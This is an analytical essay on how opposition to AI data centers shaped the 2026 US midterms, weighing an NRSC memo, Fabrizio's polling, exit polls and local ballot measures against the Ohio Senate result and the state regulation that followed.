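Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, gave Republicans very different advice in a two-page memo sent on the day of the "hoax" remark. He warned that "unqualified support for building more AI data centers is a losing position". Isenstadt (2026) published the main points on 15 September in *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*. Republican strategists told Isenstadt that candidates had been "all over the map", which is a predictable result of letting each one adapt to local opinion.

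Fabrizio gave candidates a script with three steps:

1. "Validate" voters' worries about bills, the power grid and water.
2. "Draw the line" by refusing to support projects that make families subsidize them or that harm the surrounding community.
3. Argue that a project should go ahead only if the company supplies its own power, protects ratepayers and safeguards local water.

He thought the order mattered because it made voters' concerns the test a project had to pass, instead of asking voters to set them aside. He told candidates never to say "I support building more data centers", because opponents would put the clip in an ad. He also told them not to begin with jobs or China, dismiss local concerns, or defend a particular project before they knew what it would cost. Trump had done most of these things in the previous month.

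His polling helps check the NRSC's claim, made without figures, that Americans preferred conditions to a ban "by overwhelming margins". Among registered voters, 61% favored allowing construction with conditions and 28% favored prohibiting data centers altogether, although the options did not include a temporary moratorium, which several Democrats were proposing. Without conditions, voters opposed more construction by 65% to 24%.

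The most demanding advice from Fabrizio, Trump's pollster, was that candidates make clear the conditions were enforceable, not voluntary commitments from technology companies. Neither the pledge nor the Ratepayer Protection Act, which all the Senate Republicans supported two weeks later, meets that standard. Schumer and Fabrizio had both found this weakness in the Republican position.

Blaettler could have cited Fabrizio's memo as evidence that Republicans were putting on a show. Fabrizio wrote that a candidate who took his approach would stop being a defender of technology companies and become "the person imposing rules on them", which describes how the candidate would look to voters. But a candidate who followed all of his advice would have had to support compulsory rules. The party's actual policy was weaker than the one its pollster told candidates to talk about.

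### What the industry conceded and disputed

The companies that received the memo did not respond to it in the reports by Axios, ABC News or WCPO. The closest to a reply came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who spoke about the backlash in general in Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*, published on the day of the leak. He said companies had to "show up, listen, and directly respond with specifics", particularly on electricity and water, and make sure the community got a good deal.

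Lehane conceded more than the NRSC had asked for. The committee had described a problem with voters' perceptions, but Lehane accepted that residents were asking reasonable questions about real costs. He gave no specifics in the remarks Axios quoted, though OpenAI had signed the pledge.

Advocacy groups friendly to the industry were more inclined to blame poor communication. An unnamed AI advocate told Mitchell that people had "a right to be upset" because nobody had made a convincing case to them for data centers, and that their real worry was AI as a whole. In the Annenberg survey, heavy AI users opposed local data centers almost as often as non-users did, which gives some reason to doubt that AI as a whole was the real worry. Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, thought the administration's public relations had been sufficient and called the pledge "a huge step in the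 right direction".

Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who leads the pro-AI Innovation Council, cited the example of Quincy, Washington, a town of 8,500 people. He told Mitchell that data centers there had paid for their own power and covered 57% of property taxes. The town had built a hospital, a high school, a library and an aquatic center, he said, and its poverty rate had fallen from 29% to 6%. A large taxpayer can clearly transform the budget of a town that small, but it is much less certain that the data centers caused the whole fall in poverty. A community that grants generous tax breaks would also collect less tax. At least ten states lose more than $100 million a year to tax incentives for data centers, according to Gioino.

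Trump's claim that "the jobs are enormous" is true mainly during construction. Gioino cites a $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which employs more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction but will keep about 300 once it is built. He also cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure that a typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs in the long run. The Chamber represents business, so it had no obvious reason to understate the number.

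Trump's claims about the national economy were better supported. Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share a year earlier. But that growth does little for people who live near a data center and see their electricity bills rise.

Trump also said in July that electricity bills would "actually come down", because companies would generate more power than they needed and put the rest into the grid. But ICF, a consulting company, estimated that growing demand for electricity could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, Boak and Daly reported. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states including Ohio, linked data centers to $23 billion in price increases for customers through 2028.

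The PJM figure also suggests a gap in the Ratepayer Protection Act. A company can pay for every new line and transformer serving its data center and still raise everyone's power prices, because it competes for a limited supply. The pledge is meant to address this by having companies bring new generation, but that works only if the new plants start running as soon as the data centers do.

### Money and terms for communities

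Some companies offered communities money. In the week before the memo, Meta announced a $1 billion fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. It was also advertising the jobs and tax revenue that its projects bring. A developer in Pennsylvania offered residents $10,000 checks as part of a package of community benefits. The Innovation Council publicized the package as an example for others.

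If a household's electricity bill rose from $150 a month to $210, the top of ICF's range, a $10,000 check would cover the increase for almost 14 years. But the costs of a new power line can fall on all of a utility's customers, including many who live too far from the data center to receive a check, and a fund for teachers does not lower anyone's electricity bill. For customers who receive no check, the terms on which a data center buys its power matter more than its gifts.

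OpenAI published a broader offer only after the election. By 5 November, two days after the vote, it had released a National Community Compact and a policy blueprint for its data center campuses. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) saw them as an apparent response to Democratic victories and called the contents "friendly carrots". OpenAI probably started on the documents before it knew the results, since companies rarely write a national policy in two days.

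## What the November election showed about the competing readings

Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted on 3 November 2026, and Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, certified the state's results on 4 December. About 4.7 million Ohioans voted, or 59.2% of those registered, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026), which does not give the candidates' totals. The NRSC had warned the AI companies in the memo that Husted might lose, but the reasons it gave are much harder to check than the result.

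### Brown's margin and Acton's

News organizations called the Senate race shortly after 11 p.m. on election night, when Brown led by about two points. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) reports an Associated Press count of 48.6% to 46.5% with 87% of the vote counted. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) gives CNN's figures as 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% counted. A lead of that size is roughly 90,000 votes out of 4.7 million. A recount in Lucas County later found more than 2,500 missing votes and flipped a state House race, but an error of that size could not have changed the Senate result.

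Brown's lead probably grew as officials counted the remaining votes. *Final Unofficial Results in State and Federal Elections* (Dennison, 2026) shows Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, about five points ahead of Vivek Ramaswamy on election night. *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results* (Kasler, 2026) gives her margin two days later as nearly eight points. If the late votes split in much the same way in both races, Brown won by four or five points.

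| Ohio contest | Stage of the count | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2024 | Final | Trump by 11.2 points |
| Senate, 2024 | Final | Moreno over Brown by 3.6 points |
| Senate, 2026 | Election night, 87–88% counted | Brown over Husted by about 2 points |
| Governor, 2026 | Election night | Acton over Ramaswamy by about 5 points |
| Governor, 2026 | Two days later | Acton over Ramaswamy by nearly 8 points |

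The comparison with Acton casts doubt on the NRSC's claim that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted and Ramaswamy faced the same voters on the same day under the same unpopular president. Husted had helped bring data centers to Ohio, while Ramaswamy could say he had no part in it. If the issue was hurting Husted more than anything else, one might have expected him to do worse than Ramaswamy, as he had in the June Fox News poll. Instead, he was doing about three points better on election night.

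But the two men differed in other ways. Husted had won statewide office before, and Ramaswamy had not. Husted also had far more help than most candidates get. Republicans spent more than $200 million on advertising in Ohio to defend him, according to *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win* (Lotz, 2026). Without the data center issue, he might have finished even further ahead of Ramaswamy, and perhaps won. So the comparison is evidence against the idea that Husted's record made him run behind the rest of his party's ticket, but not against the idea that it lost him votes.

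With a two-point margin, Husted would have drawn level if one voter in a hundred had switched to him from Brown, and with a five-point margin, he would have needed two or three in a hundred. Data centers could easily have changed that many votes, but so could electricity bills, grocery prices or Brown's long record in the state. The NRSC had made the stronger claim that data centers mattered more than any of these.

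### What voters told the exit pollsters

More than half of midterm voters said AI data centers were a major factor for them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited NBC's exit poll and described the majority as people who called data centers either a crucial or a major factor in their vote. Respondents were therefore rating how much the issue mattered to them, not choosing it from a list of issues. CBS News added that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

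Large majorities nationally and in all the Senate battlegrounds opposed building a data center in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition had "benefited Democratic candidates". But most Republicans opposed a local data center too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

A pattern like that can appear even if the issue changes no votes. Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans vote, and 45 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans oppose a local data center. If everyone votes for their usual party, 60% of the opponents vote Democratic, and 60% of the Republicans are opponents. Both figures match what CBS News described, although nobody switched parties.

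Many voters also call several issues important at once, so a voter can call data centers a major factor and still put other issues ahead of them. In an NBC News poll from October, people had to name the single most important issue facing the country, and only 3% named AI data centers. Reason's subheading, which says that a majority considered data centers "a top issue", therefore goes further than the exit poll.

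Reason answered that even 3% was a sharp rise, because almost nobody would have named data centers in 2024. It added that the largest group in the NBC poll named the cost of living, which may include worries about electricity bills, as in the August Fox News poll. But the NBC poll does not show how much of the anger about prices came from data centers, and voters upset about rent or food may not have been thinking about them.

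A survey by Hart Research for Climate Power offers some support for the link between data centers and prices. Voters blamed AI data centers more than anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump, for making energy prices worse, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). By Election Day, voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers. Climate Power said neither party had an edge in August.

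That change over time is better evidence than a single rating because it suggests that opinion moved during the campaign. But Climate Power had spent the summer urging Democrats to campaign on data centers, so it had a strong interest in publicizing a result that supported its advice. Democrats also had the advantage on every issue except immigration in the NBC exit polls, according to Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*. Some voters who already supported a Democrat for other reasons would naturally have said that they also trusted Democrats on data centers.

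The Hart survey also suggests that many voters found it believable that Republicans were serving the industry while promising to restrain it, as Blaettler alleged. Among battleground voters, 56% thought Trump and his party cared more about data centers than about ordinary Americans, while 20% disagreed. The survey does not show what individual candidates intended.

Exit pollsters interview people only once, after they have heard months of advertising and voted. To find out how many votes the issue changed, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after the ads began and look at those who changed their minds. In Ohio, the most useful group would be people who supported Trump in 2024 and then voted for Brown.

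### The local ballot measures

Data center regulation was not on most ballots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But communities voted on 41 local measures related to data centers, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centers won all but two, Reason reported the day after the election. Most of the measures that passed were in Ohio and Illinois, according to Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) in the left-leaning Intercept.

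These votes are the best evidence that the public dislike of data centers was real. People were voting on data centers directly, rather than choosing between Brown and Husted or judging Trump, and their votes had consequences that answers to a pollster do not. Common Dreams and Truthout had treated the memo as an admission that the industry was unpopular, and opponents' 39 wins in 41 measures support them on that point. However, opponents probably organized measures where feeling was already strong, so the results are not a representative sample of the country.

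The measures also raise doubts about the NRSC's claim that Americans preferred conditions to a ban "by overwhelming margins". Voters in many places chose to stop construction when they had the chance. But voters can usually only approve or reject a local measure, and most voters in Fabrizio's poll had preferred a third option, construction with conditions. Some of them would probably vote for a ban if the only alternative were no new restrictions. Several communities also approved tighter zoning, which is closer to a condition than to a ban.

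The measures cannot show how data centers affected the Senate race, because a resident could vote for both a local ban and Husted. The precinct results might show an effect. If Husted did worse relative to Ramaswamy in the towns that voted on data centers than elsewhere in Ohio, that would be good evidence that his own record had hurt him.

### How commentators explained the results

Reason conceded on 4 November that it had been "the data center election after all". The magazine supports building data centers and called the public's turn against them a "moral panic". Its writer Christian Britschgi argued that voters had punished Trump's party partly because Trump was perhaps the only national politician still praising the industry. But he thought it "silly" to credit such lopsided results to one issue when Republicans were unpopular on almost everything.

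Mansoor made a broader case the next day, noting that the incoming Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new data centers. All three took tougher positions than their "incumbent Republican opponents", according to the article. But only Greg Abbott of Texas was an incumbent, and the contrast in Ohio was weaker than this suggests, since Acton's moratorium and Ramaswamy's promised halt were both conditional.

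The article also quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, who hoped the industry would see it had done "a very poor job of considering public concern". Her complaint that the companies had listened poorly fits the ballot measures better than Husted and Bessent's criticism of the companies' explanations, because many voters already had a data center nearby or a proposal for one.

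*How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Miller, 2026), published by the local station Fox 5 Atlanta on 14 November, called data centers a "clear loser" of the midterms apart from any party or candidate. This is the most cautious of the three claims and the easiest to defend. Voters can restrict data centers and elect people who promise to do so, even if the issue did not cause any particular senator's defeat.

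### Trump, prices and the national swing

Before the vote, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, offered a simpler explanation of the Ohio race. He told Stevenson, "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." He thought Trump had given away Republicans' usual advantage in the state and that economic worries had made the race more competitive.

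The results elsewhere fit this account. Zuckerman and Tobias reported that Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina. Husted's record as lieutenant governor cannot explain the Republican loss in South Carolina. Democrats gained in the Ohio legislature too, and Kasler (2026) reported in *Election results headed for certification* that recounts alone confirmed three more House seats for them there.

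Brown's improvement on his last result was also fairly modest. He lost by 3.6 points in 2024 and led by about two on election night, a swing of less than six points. Niven had described Trump as "20 points underwater", meaning that his disapproval rating was that much higher than his approval rating. Trump's unpopularity could account for a swing of that size even if data centers had no effect, though Brown also had to overcome very heavy spending against him.

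Niven also thought data centers mattered. In October he told Stanton (2026), in *Map Shows Where Data Centers Are Being Built in Ohio*, that they had "proven to be a powerful wedge issue for Democrats" because so many were in strongly Republican rural counties. The two opinions are compatible. Rural Republicans who were unhappy with Trump might have stayed loyal in an ordinary year, and a nearby data center could have given some of them a reason to support Brown. Zuckerman and Tobias similarly combined the explanations, writing that affordability and data center expansion had both "played heavily" in the campaign.

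### When both candidates criticized data centers

By the autumn, voters in several important races had no candidate who defended the industry. In Ohio, Brown and Husted both called for guardrails, and each claimed to be the stronger candidate on the issue, as Stanton reported. Levy (2026) reported in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* that both candidates for governor of Texas had turned against data centers by 18 August. In Michigan, both Senate candidates wanted a moratorium. In Wisconsin, the candidates for governor had almost the same policy.

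Democrats won all of these races, and the candidates' stated policies on data centers cannot explain much of that. Voters may have remembered which Republicans had courted the industry, or doubted their new promises. They may also have been voting on other issues.

The Texas and Pennsylvania races help distinguish these possibilities. Abbott and Shapiro had both courted the industry and then tightened their rules over the summer. Abbott lost, while Shapiro kept his office and his party won full control of the state government. If having promoted data centers were enough to defeat an incumbent, Shapiro should have been in trouble too. Two races are very few to reason from, and Shapiro may have had strengths that Abbott lacked, but belonging to Trump's party seems to have hurt more than having promoted data centers.

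The evidence from advertising is mixed. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, according to AdImpact figures that Climate Power published and NJTODAY.NEWS reported. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. By August, NPR had counted a little over $45 million, split almost evenly between the parties. The NRSC was right that the campaign against data centers would spread well beyond Ohio, and Democrats clearly believed it was working.

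Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis by Dave Vorland that Reason cited. Just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to talk about other issues. The NRSC's August polling had suggested the opposite about these messages.

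Reason suggested that Democrats could no longer distinguish themselves once Republicans had also turned against data centers. That would explain why the ads gained them little, but not why the candidates who ran them did worse. A more likely explanation is that Democrats used the issue mainly in difficult seats, where they had more need to appeal to rural Republicans than in safe ones. Candidates in difficult seats get fewer votes whatever they advertise. Vorland's comparison would need to account for how Republican each place was to show that the ads had failed.

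The NRSC and the operatives may also both have been right when they spoke. The committee had praised Brown's ads for bringing voters "new information", which was no longer new by late October, after hundreds of millions of dollars of advertising.

### The memo's forecast after the vote

Axios, which had published the memo in August, returned to it on election night. Lotz recalled the NRSC's warning that the attacks on data centers were working, and listed both those attacks and Brown's name recognition as sources of Republican "heartburn". Reason's article did not mention the memo, although the committee's claims would have supported its argument.

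The NRSC had predicted that if people blamed data centers for a Husted defeat, politicians elsewhere would avoid them. Husted lost, and commentators put a good share of the blame on data centers, though most also blamed Trump or prices.

*AI's blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026) reports that Democrats gained full control of government in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and that their legislators plan to regulate the industry more strictly, with tougher laws on energy, water and local oversight. In interviews for the article, a dozen legislative leaders and returning lawmakers said they intended to act quickly. Michigan Democrats already have a package of legislation to limit increases in electricity bills, preserve water supplies and curb nondisclosure agreements.

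Governors are moving in the same direction. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that Climate Power had counted at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who had acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who had promised similar steps. In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger's plan gives priority for grid connections to data centers that invest in clean power. The Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) also predicted that tougher regulation would follow the Democratic victories.

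In early December these were mostly plans. Many state legislatures did not meet until January and several new governors had yet to take office, so many new laws could hardly have passed within a month of the vote. The clearest immediate effects were in the communities that had passed their own restrictions. In Texas, by contrast, regulators had already resumed issuing permits.

Many of the Democrats' plans also stop short of the avoidance that the NRSC predicted. Spanberger's plan offers developers faster access to the grid if they meet conditions, and the Michigan bills would regulate data centers without banning them. Trump still supports data centers. "We're going to fight very hard for the data centers," he said at the White House later in November.

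These plans are also hard to attribute to Ohio in particular. On 18 August, the date of the memo, Levy was already reporting that more governors were changing their positions or restricting data centers, and that local boards had been rejecting a growing number of projects for much of the past year. Legislators in Michigan and Pennsylvania had the same polls and faced angry residents of their own before Husted lost.
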